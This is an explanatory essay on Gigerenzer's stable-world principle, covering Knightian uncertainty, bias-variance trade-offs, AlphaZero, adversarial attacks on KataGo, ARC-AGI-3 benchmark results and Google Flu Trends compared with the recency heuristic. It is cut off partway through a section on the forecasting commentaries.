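# The stable-world principle and whether foundation models escape it

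## What the stable-world principle says

The stable-world principle is Gerd Gigerenzer's claim that complex algorithms excel at predictions and decisions when the rules stay fixed and examples are plentiful, as in chess, but lose their advantage when the world can change in unexpected ways, as in epidemics and financial markets. In those cases, he argues, simple rules and human judgment hold up better. The complex algorithms he means have many fitted parameters, which are numbers that a computer adjusts until the output matches past data. Gigerenzer is a German psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin who has studied how people decide for about five decades. Much of his work concerns heuristics, simple rules that deliberately ignore some of the available information.

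Gigerenzer (2023) gives the fullest wording of the principle in *Psychological AI*. He writes that complex algorithms "work best in well-defined, stable situations" with plenty of data, while the human mind "has evolved to deal with uncertainty", whether the data are big or small. He used the name slightly earlier in *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about a book he published in 2022.

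"Work best" can be read in two ways. Read literally, it means that algorithms do better at some tasks than at others, such as better at chess than at predicting flu. That is hard to deny, and it is true of people too, who forecast eclipses better than elections. The more substantive reading compares an algorithm with a rival in the same situation, but the second half of the principle only hints at this comparison. Gigerenzer's examples do make it, and the result is often a tie. He reports that simple algorithms with a few cues typically match complex ones, while using less data, at predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or how children in fragile families will fare. In his best-known example, Google's failed flu-forecasting service, the complex algorithm clearly lost. In the Behavioral Scientist interview he goes further and calls algorithms "not good" whenever human behavior is involved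 or someone has to predict the future. It matters whether the complex algorithm ties or loses in a given case, because the two results support different advice.

### Risk, ambiguity and uncertainty

The principle rests on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew a century ago. Knight wanted to explain why perfect competition does not eliminate profits, and he attributed them to uncertainty that nobody can insure against, according to The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics' *Frank Hyneman Knight*. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. House fires are a risk in this sense because, although no one knows whose house will burn, fires recur often enough for an insurer to work out the odds.

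Gigerenzer connects this to an idea from the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian decision theory. In that theory, a rational person assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, updates the probabilities as evidence arrives, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Savage (1972, first published 1954) illustrates this in *Foundations of Statistics* with an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. There are two states (the sixth egg is good or rotten) and three acts (break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away). Each act has a consequence in each state, from a six-egg omelet to five ruined eggs. If the cook is also unsure whether one bad egg spoils an omelet, Savage doubles the number of states to four, and any other uncertainty the cook can name is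 handled the same way, by adding states.

A problem with a complete table of this sort is a small world. Formally it is a pair (*S*, *C*), where *S* is the set of all possible future states and *C* the set of all their consequences, and the decision-maker knows both. Gigerenzer then separates three situations:

- Risk is a small world with known probabilities. A bet on a fair roulette wheel is an example.
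- Ambiguity is a small world with unknown probabilities. Someone betting on a horse race can list every possible winner but has no long-run frequency to go by.
- Uncertainty is a large world, in which the decision-maker does not know all the states or consequences, or they change in unexpected ways. Planning a picnic is the standard example: rain is on everybody's list, but the list has no natural end.

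Under uncertainty in this sense, Gigerenzer argues, nobody can meaningfully construct a probability distribution, even a subjective one, because probabilities must add up to 1 over a list of possibilities and this list is incomplete. His usage has varied. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) treated risk and small worlds as the same thing, which leaves no place for ambiguity. The 2023 definitions are more careful.

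### The trouble with chess

Savage used two proverbs to mark the limits of his own theory. "Look before you leap" means choosing one policy now that covers every contingency, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" expresses the opposite attitude. Taken to its extreme, the first proverb would require a person to plan the rest of his life in every detail, which Savage calls "utterly ridiculous". He adds that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

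Later writers, including Savage's son in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), read this passage as marking the boundary between small worlds and the rest. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, explain that Savage excluded the picnic because unexpected things may happen, but Savage expressly set aside that worry and said that the planning itself exceeds human capacity. For him, bridge-crossing also takes place within a small world, because it means artificially narrowing one's attention to a world small enough to look before leaping in. He could not say how to choose that small world and left the choice to judgment and experience. That admission is arguably a better foundation for Gigerenzer's position than the picnic is, since it means that every formal decision depends first on a human skill that has not been formalized.

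Savage put chess *beyond* his theory, whereas Gigerenzer uses it as the model of a stable world, where algorithms do well. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, takes the second view, counting any game as a small world "almost by definition". The conflict disappears if we distinguish intractable problems from ill-defined ones, as Gigerenzer did in 2019. Chess is intractable because no person or machine can list all of its roughly 10^120 possible sequences of moves, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, and pick the best. A picnic is ill-defined because no amount of computing would complete the list of possibilities.

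A problem can be unstable or intractable without being both. Noughts and crosses and chess are both stable, but only chess is intractable. Choosing between two bus routes in a city that closes roads without notice takes almost no computation, but the problem is unstable. More computing power helps with intractability, because a chess program only has to find better moves than its opponent, and every practice game it plays follows the rules of the real match. It doesn't help with a road closure that has left no trace in the data. Heuristics can help with both kinds of problem, so a heuristic's success does not by itself show that the world was unstable. Gigerenzer cites work on Tetris, which has fixed rules and around 1.6 × 10^60 states, where simple structures in the game allow faster learning algorithms. He concedes that psychologically inspired methods may therefore be useful beyond unstable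 problems.

### Why a simple rule can win without any change

Behind the principle stands a statistical argument that predates it. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus*, set it out in 2009 with a standard formula from machine learning:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance describe a method's answers when it is fitted to many samples of the same size from one source. Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average answer, and variance measures how much the answers scatter from sample to sample. Noise is the randomness that no method can remove. A rule with no fitted parameters gives the same answer whatever the sample, so its variance is zero. It can therefore have some bias and still be more accurate than a method with less bias but more variance.

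Suppose a café sells 52 lunches on an average day, with a standard deviation of 6, and the days are independent. The noise is then 6² = 36. One owner always plans for 50 lunches, a figure from a trade handbook. Her forecast has a bias of 2 and a variance of 0, so her expected squared error is 4 + 0 + 36 = 40. A second owner plans for the average of his last four days. His forecast has no bias but a variance of 36/4 = 9, so his expected squared error is 0 + 9 + 36 = 45, which is higher than the biased forecast's. With nine days of data the two errors are equal, since 36/9 = 4, and with more than nine the average has the lower error.

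Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same pattern with daily temperatures in London in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves of rising degree to random samples of 30 days. The higher the degree, the better the curve matched the sample, yet a curve of only degree 4 predicted the other days best. They also report results from 20 data sets on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. A heuristic called take-the-best checks cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides on the first that tells the two options apart. It looked up 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for multiple regression, and predicted more accurately. (Very large models complicate the picture through an effect called double descent, in which error falls again as parameters outnumber observations.)

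The world doesn't change in any of these examples. The café's average stayed at 52 throughout, and the second owner's trouble came from having four days of data instead of forty. In the tests on the 20 data sets, the researchers fitted each method to one half of the data and tested it on the other half. This is an out-of-sample test, on held-out cases from the same population. Gigerenzer now says that such testing creates a small world, and he reserves the term "real prediction" for out-of-population tests, on a different population or a later time. By his own standard, then, some of the most famous results in which heuristics beat regression come from small worlds. They are good evidence for simple rules when data are scarce, but hardly bear on instability. His out-of-population evidence in the same paper includes models of cancer survival that researchers trained on one group of patients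 and applied to another. The result was again a draw, with equal weights for every variable doing as well as ridge and lasso regression, two methods that restrain their fitted weights to avoid overfitting.

### What change does

Now an office block opens next door, and the café's average jumps from 52 to 70 while the day-to-day scatter stays the same. The owner has seen one day of the new trade and must forecast the next. The table adds two rules to the comparison, a very long average and the recency heuristic, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one.

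| Rule | Expected squared error, average steady at 52 | Expected squared error, one day after the jump to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 40 | 436 |
| Average of the last 4 days | 45 | 227 |
| Average of the last 1,000 days | 36 | 359 |
| Same as yesterday | 72 | 72 |

In the steady café, the thousand-day average is nearly perfect and the recency heuristic is the worst of the four. After the jump the order reverses, and having a lot of data becomes a handicap because almost all of it describes the street before it had an office block. The recency heuristic now does better because it has a short memory, not because it is simple. "Always 50" is the simplest rule in the table and now does worst. A complex method could also have a short memory, for instance by testing for jumps and discarding the data from before one. Calling a method "complex" tends to conflate how many parameters it fits,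 how much data it uses and how slowly it updates. Only slow updating is directly a weakness when the world changes.

The kind of movement also matters. Noise is the ordinary scatter around 52, and a method that treats it as a real change does worse, which is why the recency heuristic loses in the steady café. With drifting parameters, the average rises slowly, say by one lunch a month as the neighborhood fills, and a trend line or an average that favors recent weeks can follow it. The office block causes a sudden shift in the average level, which forecasters call a location shift. Every method that learns only from past sales misses the first day, but methods differ in how fast they recover. Drift and sudden shifts are both forms of nonstationarity, meaning change over time in the process that generates the data.

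An unforeseen state is worse than any of these. Suppose a government closes all restaurants to stop an epidemic, and the café starts selling takeaway boxes, which the owner had never counted. Both her number and her list of possible states are then wrong. Binmore argues that a sensible person need no longer follow Bayesian updating at this point. Someone who had examined every possibility in advance could not sensibly reverse her view of which of two events is likelier merely because a third had been ruled out, but someone who had missed some possibilities might well do so on thinking again. He offers the credit crunch of 2007–2008 as a case in which people had to. Drift and sudden shifts, by contrast, can be part of a small world, provided somebody thought to put "office block opens" in the table. Gigerenzer's word "unstable" covers both foreseeable changes whose timing is unforeseeable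 and changes nobody had conceived of, and a method might cope with the first kind but fail at the second.

No rule works best in every environment, so Gigerenzer always asks which rule suits which environment. He calls this fit ecological rationality and illustrates it with two choices. In the first, a buyer is choosing between a Volvo and a Saab. Out of several hundred cars of each make, one Volvo and a dozen Saabs have broken down, but yesterday a neighbor's new Volvo broke down too. Most people would agree that one more breakdown barely changes the record, so the buyer should choose the Volvo. In the second, a parent is deciding whether to let a child swim in the river or climb trees. The parent knows of one accident among hundreds of children who swam and a dozen among hundreds who climbed, but yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbor's child in the river. The numbers are the same, but the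 sensible parent now ignores the record and goes by the latest event.

Gigerenzer uses the two cases to defend recency. He puts less emphasis on the fact that nothing in the counts distinguishes them. The parent decides when to discard the old data by using her general knowledge that crocodiles stay around and that one car's breakdown does not spread to the next.

### Why foundation models might be different

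Foundation models might supply general knowledge of that kind. A foundation model is a large model, such as OpenAI's language model GPT-4, that developers train on broad data and then apply to many tasks. Each of the older algorithms in Gigerenzer's examples learned from the history of a single problem, whereas a foundation model learns from a great many, including problems whose rules changed halfway. A jump that is unprecedented for one café may be common across ten thousand shops, in which case the model faces something closer to an out-of-sample test than an out-of-population one. The variance argument is also weaker here. Such a model may have billions of parameters, but if nobody refits it to the café, none of them depends on the café's four noisy days. In that respect it resembles the handbook figure of 50, though it draws on a much better source.

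These models can also adapt during use. One way is in-context learning, in which a trained model adjusts its answers to examples in its input while its weights (the parameters it learned in training) stay unchanged. Given a week of sales that includes the jump, it might in effect give older sales less weight. Another way is retrieval, which looks up outside information and adds it to the model's input. It could supply a news item about the office block before anyone who works there comes in for lunch. That would beat even the recency heuristic, which has to wait for a day's sales.

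Gigerenzer is skeptical of this line of thought. His 2023 paper briefly describes GPT-4 as "basically counting" which passages of words follow which. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, he calls deep neural networks a sophisticated form of regression, just as a car with a million horsepower is still a car. The description may be fair, but it doesn't settle the question, because a regression that has learned from thousands of broken trends could be good at spotting the next one. His skepticism is better supported for unforeseen states. Broad training data helps little if nothing in it resembles the event, and retrieval works only after someone has written about the event. A model that reads the news would learn of the restaurant closure within the hour, soon enough to cancel the next day's bread order but too late for an owner who signed a ten-year lease the week before.

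## Games with fixed rules and games with unknown rules

Chess is Gigerenzer's model of a stable world. Computers have been ahead of people at it since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Deep Blue searched very quickly through possible continuations and judged the resulting positions with a formula that engineers and chess masters had largely built by hand. The strongest chess programs kept to that general approach for another twenty years. Then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero, which replaced the human chess knowledge with a neural network that learned only from its own games.

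### How AlphaZero learned

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules and no other knowledge of the game, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The network takes a position and returns a probability *p* for each legal move and a value *v*, an estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. They improve through a loop:

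1. Search. Before each move, the program explores continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates as probable or that have worked out well so far in the search. It uses *v* to judge the positions it reaches. This produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
2. Play. The program picks a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the rules declare a result *z* (+1, 0 or −1).
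3. Train. For the positions in the finished games, the program adjusts the network's weights to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the error it reduces is (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*.
4. Repeat. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better games to learn from.

The loop depends on the rules to determine which position follows each move and who has won. The rules give the program a perfect simulator, so it can generate as many games as its hardware allows, all under the same rules as the eventual match. The café owner who averaged four days of sales could not get a thousand more days like them by Friday, but AlphaZero can always generate more games, so variance matters little.

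Starting from random play, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. It beat the leading program in each: Stockfish, Elmo and DeepMind's own AlphaGo Zero. Against Stockfish it won 28 games out of 100 and lost none.

The training method carried over from game to game, but the trained networks did not. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. If the chess authorities changed how the knight moves, DeepMind could write the new rule into the simulator and train again. That works when somebody announces the change and can express it in code, but Gigerenzer worries about other kinds of change.

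### Losing at Go under the same rules

Fixed rules determine the result of each move, but which positions come up depends on the players. Self-play in a simulator therefore supplies unlimited data about positions that players like AlphaZero tend to reach, but hardly any about positions that only a very unusual opponent would steer toward. Training cannot cover every position because of the same intractability that led Savage to exclude chess from his theory.

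KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play in much the same way and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues kept a copy of KataGo fixed and trained a second program purely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by exploiting a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

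Extra search did not reliably help. The attacker could still beat KataGo when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then learned to carry out the attack by hand and won convincingly against a range of superhuman Go programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the training data. This helped, but KataGo could still be beaten. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers adapted an earlier attacker to the retrained program, and the adapted attacker won 56% of its games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The attacker used a bigger, more oblong ring. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture, but newly trained attackers beat both defenses.

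According to the stable-world principle, complex algorithms do well when the rules are fixed and data are unlimited. Go meets both conditions, yet KataGo lost to a poor player, so the conditions are not sufficient. Both are properties of the game, whereas KataGo lost because the positions it met differed from those it had trained on. Such a difference may do little harm when strange positions arise only by chance, since they will be rare, but an opponent who seeks them out can produce them in almost every game.

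This result only partly supports human judgment. A person can see that the ring is in danger, which KataGo failed to detect. But another algorithm found the weakness by playing a great many games against a fixed opponent, and the human expert learned the trick from that algorithm. People who play normal Go against KataGo still lose.

### Taking the rules away

AlphaZero and KataGo had the rules from the start. Players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, must work out the rules themselves. They see a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can use at most five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. They are not told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so players can rely only on very basic expectations, such as that objects persist and may collide. The first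 level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which are harder and use mostly different mechanics. The designers had reason to hide them. When they gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle from an earlier ARC benchmark as a bare array of numbers, its reasoning mentioned the correct colors, although nobody had supplied the color code. That points to leakage, the presence of test data or close relatives of it in a model's training data. (The earlier benchmarks used static puzzles, on which brief extra training of a model at test time had worked well.)

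Ten members of the public tried each game. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished every level of each game it kept, not that a typical person finishes them all.

Scores depend on efficiency as well as success:

level score = (human baseline actions / the system's actions)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, however long the system reasons between them. The score for a level cannot exceed 115%, an unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. If a system finishes the first three levels with twice the baseline number of actions and then gets stuck, it scores 25% on each of those levels and (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10% on the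 game. If it had matched the baseline on those levels, it would have scored 40%. A system that scores 10% may therefore understand a fair amount of the game, though one that scores near zero usually got almost nowhere.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

| Month in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | No special harness | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | No special harness | 30.16% |
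| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March figure, from the paper's April revision, was the best score of any leading model at release. Gigerenzer could fairly have cited it. In a preview contest the year before, a small neural network had scored 12.58% by learning to predict which actions would change the screen and trying as many promising ones as it could. The contest used other games, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but this modest search method seemed well ahead of the largest models.

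Part of the human lead may have come from better visual perception. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games as short strings of text, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. The text versions were not exact equivalents, since some of the puzzles are spatial. The ARC Prize Foundation had concluded that reading the screen was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used a harness from Duke University. But that harness let the model run code on earlier screens, which might have made them easier to read. If perception accounts for some of the gap, the March result was weaker evidence about how models handle unfamiliar rules than it seemed.

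A harness is the software that passes each screen to a model and returns the model's move to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that produced the September scores. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to fit the model's context window.

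Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI had seen the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model went from completing at most one level of a game to completing all six when past reasoning was kept and the conversation was compressed.

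The Standard harness is the fair basis for measuring progress between models. On it, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Some coverage compared the 7.8% with the 99.9% from the Provider Adapter harness, which mixes the two set-ups. The Provider Adapter score seems more relevant to whether a machine can learn unfamiliar rules at all, because the human players also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. On that harness, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

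Not everyone accepts the higher score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's records rest on heavy prompt optimization. ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't support that objection for this benchmark, since remembering and compressing are general functions that contain no hints about the games. The objection fits handmade harnesses better. With the Duke harness, the same model did very well on one game but scored 0% on another. The vendor Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, but that figure is self-reported, and anyone can get 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

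Training is harder to rule out as an explanation. A developer could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them without seeing any of the hidden games. The hidden games would then be closer to an out-of-sample test than an out-of-population one. ARC Prize tries to discount such gains on its leaderboard, but outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's training data. A model trained this way would still have to work out the goal of each new game.

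### Learning a new small world

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added a model of the moving guards, and checked the model's predictions against what happened on the screen. In effect, it built the kind of simulator that AlphaZero's designers had supplied, then used it to plan.

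Under a literal reading of Gigerenzer's definition, a player on the first turn of such a game faces uncertainty because she does not know all the states or their consequences. The stable-world principle suggests that people would keep their advantage there, but they had lost it by September. This is evidence against the broader version of the claim, that unfamiliarity alone is enough to make a complex algorithm fail.

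His definition also covers consequences that change in unexpected ways, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test that part. *VISTA* (2026) describes the levels of a game as sharing the same underlying mechanics, even as they introduce new objects and constraints. For example, a key that pushes a block on the first level does not start pulling it on the fourth. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. What a player learns stays true until the end of the game, so old evidence never becomes a handicap, whereas it did for the café after the office block opened.

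A harder test would be easy to build. It would swap two keys halfway through a game without notice and count the actions people and models waste before they adjust, which would show how quickly each gives up a rule that used to work. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) offers a starting point, with recordings of people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3, matching runs by AI agents, and annotations of the errors and corrections. However, those errors concern rules that stayed the same, and a player who has misread the game can press undo and try again, which a public health agency that misreads an epidemic cannot do.

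## Google Flu Trends and the forecast that repeated last week's figure

Google Flu Trends (GFT) was an online service that estimated current flu levels in the United States from people's Google searches. Google launched it in November 2008 and closed it in 2015. Its failure is Gigerenzer's best-known example.

The service existed because official flu data are slow. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, collects reports from doctors on the share of visits by patients with flu-like symptoms. The CDC takes one to two weeks to publish each week's figure, whereas Google has its search data within a day. GFT was meant to fill the gap with a nowcast, an estimate of the present released before the official figure.

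### Forty-five searches out of fifty million

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how a team from Google and the CDC built the first version. They counted weekly searches in each of nine regions for the country's 50 million most common queries. For every query in every region, they fitted a small model that predicted the CDC's figure from that query alone, 450 million models in all. They ranked the queries by how well these models matched weeks held back from the fitting, then added up the searches for the best ones. The total tracked flu most closely when it included the top 45. Accuracy dropped steeply once the total included number 81, "oscar nominations", a search that rises in winter for reasons unrelated to flu.

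The final formula was short:

logit(*P*) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(*Q*)

Here *P* is the share of doctor visits that are flu-related, *Q* is the share of all searches that use one of the 45 queries, and logit(*x*) means ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The team fitted the coefficients β₀ and β₁ to data from 2003 to 2007, then tested the formula on 42 later weeks. Its estimates for those weeks had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

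This formula is surprisingly small for an algorithm that became known for its complexity. It has two fitted coefficients and adds up the 45 queries without weighting them separately, much like tallying, a heuristic that counts every cue equally. The complexity was in selecting the queries. The team chose from 50 million candidates using only 128 weeks of data per region, so some queries were bound to match the flu season by chance, including "high school basketball", which made the top 100.

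The training data also covered only winter flu, because the CDC published no figures outside the flu season in those years. The team warned that in a pandemic, worried but healthy people might search for flu and push the estimates too high.

### Too low in 2009, too high in 2012

GFT's estimates were wrong when swine flu reached the United States in the spring of 2009, but accounts differ on whether they were too high or too low. The textbook section *Forecasting and nowcasting* describes a dramatic overestimate caused by public fear, the error GFT's designers had warned about. But the two studies it cites for this both found the opposite. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, reports that the original model underestimated flu-related visits by an average of 1.4 percentage points during the pandemic.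 The team left two weeks of very heavy media coverage out of its accuracy statistics, which might have hidden a short burst of anxious searching. However, an independent study, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013), also found no overestimate at the peak of the spring wave, when GFT's national estimate was 1.5% and the official figure was 2.7%.

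The cause seems to have been a change in what people searched for. Nearly half the search volume in the original model came from queries about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, and their symptoms. During the pandemic, people made these searches less often than the level of flu would have suggested. The timing may have mattered too, since people who fall ill in June may search for different things than people who fall ill in January.

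In September 2009, Google introduced a new model that used about 160 queries, most of them more directly about flu, and trained it on data that included the first wave of the pandemic. The new model did well that autumn, when its national estimate peaked at 7.1% and the official figure at 7.7%. It then erred in the opposite direction from the old model, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate peaked at 10.6%, against an official 6.1%. As Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) note in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, GFT was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, then shut it down.

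Google may have caused part of this itself. According to *Forecasting and nowcasting*, the company seems to have begun suggesting related searches in 2011 to people who typed symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". This would have led to more health searches for the same amount of illness. GFT's formula treated the relationship between flu and searching as fixed, but that relationship had changed even though the flu itself had not changed in any unusual way.

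Correlation, the measure Google relied on when it first tested GFT, hid both failures. An estimate that is always twice the true figure correlates perfectly with it. Olson and colleagues found that GFT still explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in the official figures during the winter of 2012–13, when its estimates were badly wrong.

### The test against last week's figure

Gigerenzer is one of the four authors of the 2022 paper, which compares GFT with the recency heuristic. The rule is

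*p*(*t*) = *o*(*t* − 1)

where *p*(*t*) is the prediction for week *t* and *o*(*t* − 1) is the CDC's figure for the week before.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared the heuristic with GFT over every week for which GFT estimates exist, from March 2007 to August 2015. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of a method's misses regardless of direction, was 0.20 percentage points for the heuristic and 0.38 for GFT. The heuristic also came closer in a majority of weeks in each of the ten regions the CDC now uses. For comparison, the researchers tested a linear regression on last week's figure, whose two parameters they refitted every week, and a rule that predicted this week would match the same week a year earlier.

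These results used the CDC's final figures, which weren't available at the time because they include reports that doctors sent in late. In a footnote, the paper repeats the test with the figures the CDC first published, for the weeks where these survive.

| Method | Information used | How it keeps up to date | Error, final figures | Error, first-published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency heuristic | Last week's official figure | New figure every week | 0.20 | 0.27 |
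| Two-parameter regression | Last week's official figure | Refitted every week | About 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | This week's searches | Three revisions, 2009 to 2014 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Same week last year | Official figure from a year ago | New figure every week, a year old | 0.73 | Not reported |

For scale, flu-like illness accounted for about 1.9% of visits on average in the weeks with first-published figures. On these figures, the heuristic's error is still lower than GFT's, but by about a third instead of nearly half, and the regression's error is now lower than the heuristic's. (The heuristic still has a lower median relative error than the regression.) Some of the change is unrelated to data quality. GFT's error also rose, although its archived estimates were the same in both tests, so that part must be due to the different weeks or the different figures used for scoring.

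The basic finding is solid. Over eight years, repeating the CDC's latest number would have given a better estimate than Google's. The paper presents this heuristic as psychology, citing a nineteenth-century "law of recency" about which experiences come to mind most easily, but forecasters have long known the same rule as the naive forecast. The test included no human forecasters, so it bears on the principle's claim about simple rules but not its claim about human judgment.

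### What the comparison mixes together

The paper attributes the result to the instability of flu and of search behavior. It argues that a model trained on years of winter flu cannot predict a summer outbreak well, while a rule that uses only last week's figure adapts at once. It also credits the rule's zero variance.

But the heuristic and GFT differed in more than complexity. The heuristic used the CDC's own figures, which GFT's original formula left out, and it took in a new one every week, while Google went years between revisions of the formula. Recent figures for the thing being forecast would probably give a simple method an advantage over a more complex one that lacked them, so the heuristic's better results don't tell us whether complexity made GFT's forecasts worse.

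The other two rules in the table help separate these explanations. The regression has two fitted parameters and the heuristic has none, but both use the same up-to-date information and perform about equally well. "Same week last year" is as simple as the recency heuristic and also uses official data, yet its error is nearly twice GFT's. Among these rules, accuracy depended heavily on how recent the data were and hardly at all on the number of parameters. However, none of them is a complex method with access to the CDC's latest figures.

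The paper does argue against frequent updating as the cure. GFT's average error was 0.38 over the whole period and still 0.38 without the weeks before the 2009 revision, which the paper takes as evidence that the revision didn't help. This compares different periods, and the later one includes the winter of 2012–13. Cook and colleagues compared the old and new models on the same weeks. In the second wave of the pandemic, the root mean square error was 2.3 percentage points for the old model and 0.7 for the new one. Part of that period was in the new model's training data, but most of it came after the launch. The revision apparently worked until people's search habits changed again, and Google didn't make another for almost four years.

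### Combining searches with official figures

Other researchers did give the official figures to more complex methods. In the best-known critique of GFT, published in 2014, Lazer and co-authors found that regressions on earlier CDC reports were more accurate than GFT, but they also tried combining the two. Yang, Santillana and Kou combined them in 2015 in a model called ARGO. *Forecasting and nowcasting* credits both teams with avoiding GFT's main problems, which were that it barely beat simple extrapolation and became less accurate over time.

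Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, ran the cleanest comparison. Each week they refitted a standard forecasting model, which predicts a series from its own recent values and errors, on a sliding window of recent data. One version used only the CDC's figures, and the other also used GFT's estimate for the current week. Over 2010 to 2013, which includes GFT's worst period, adding GFT reduced the mean absolute error by between 16% and 53%, depending on the length of the window. The 53% reduction came from a four-week window, which is so short that the version without GFT did unusually badly. With a sixteen-week window, the reduction was 21%.

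GFT's estimates could improve a forecast despite their errors because they were often right about changes in the level of flu, even when they were wrong about the level itself. Suppose GFT's estimate for last week was 6% and the CDC has now published 4%. If GFT's estimate for this week is 7%, a sensible forecaster subtracts the two points by which last week's was too high and predicts 5%, which is the official figure plus the one-point rise in GFT's estimate. A model that is refitted every week can learn this kind of correction and drop it when it stops working.

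Preis and Moat used revised CDC figures, so their test was slightly unrealistic. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, used the figures available at the time. They also found that GFT did poorly on its own. Its mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figure for the same week, even excluding the winter of 2012–13. They then corrected GFT with a random forest, a complex method that averages the output of many decision trees. Its inputs were the three latest official figures and GFT's estimates for the current week and the three weeks before. The correction cut GFT's squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the CDC's first figure for the same week. That figure appears six days after the week ends, so a user of the recency heuristic would have had to rely on the previous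 week's figure.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that complex algorithms lose their advantage whenever the world is unstable, since the random forest faced the same epidemics and changes in searching as GFT. Gigerenzer's practical advice holds up better. He and his co-authors want researchers to test every complex model against a simple heuristic, which would have exposed GFT's problem within a season or two.

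### Simple or adaptable?

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the 2022 paper with several commentaries. In one of them, *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2021), the Oxford economist Jennifer Castle accepts that the heuristic beat GFT but thinks the paper conflates simplicity with adaptability. She thinks the heuristic does well because it recovers quickly from a location shift.

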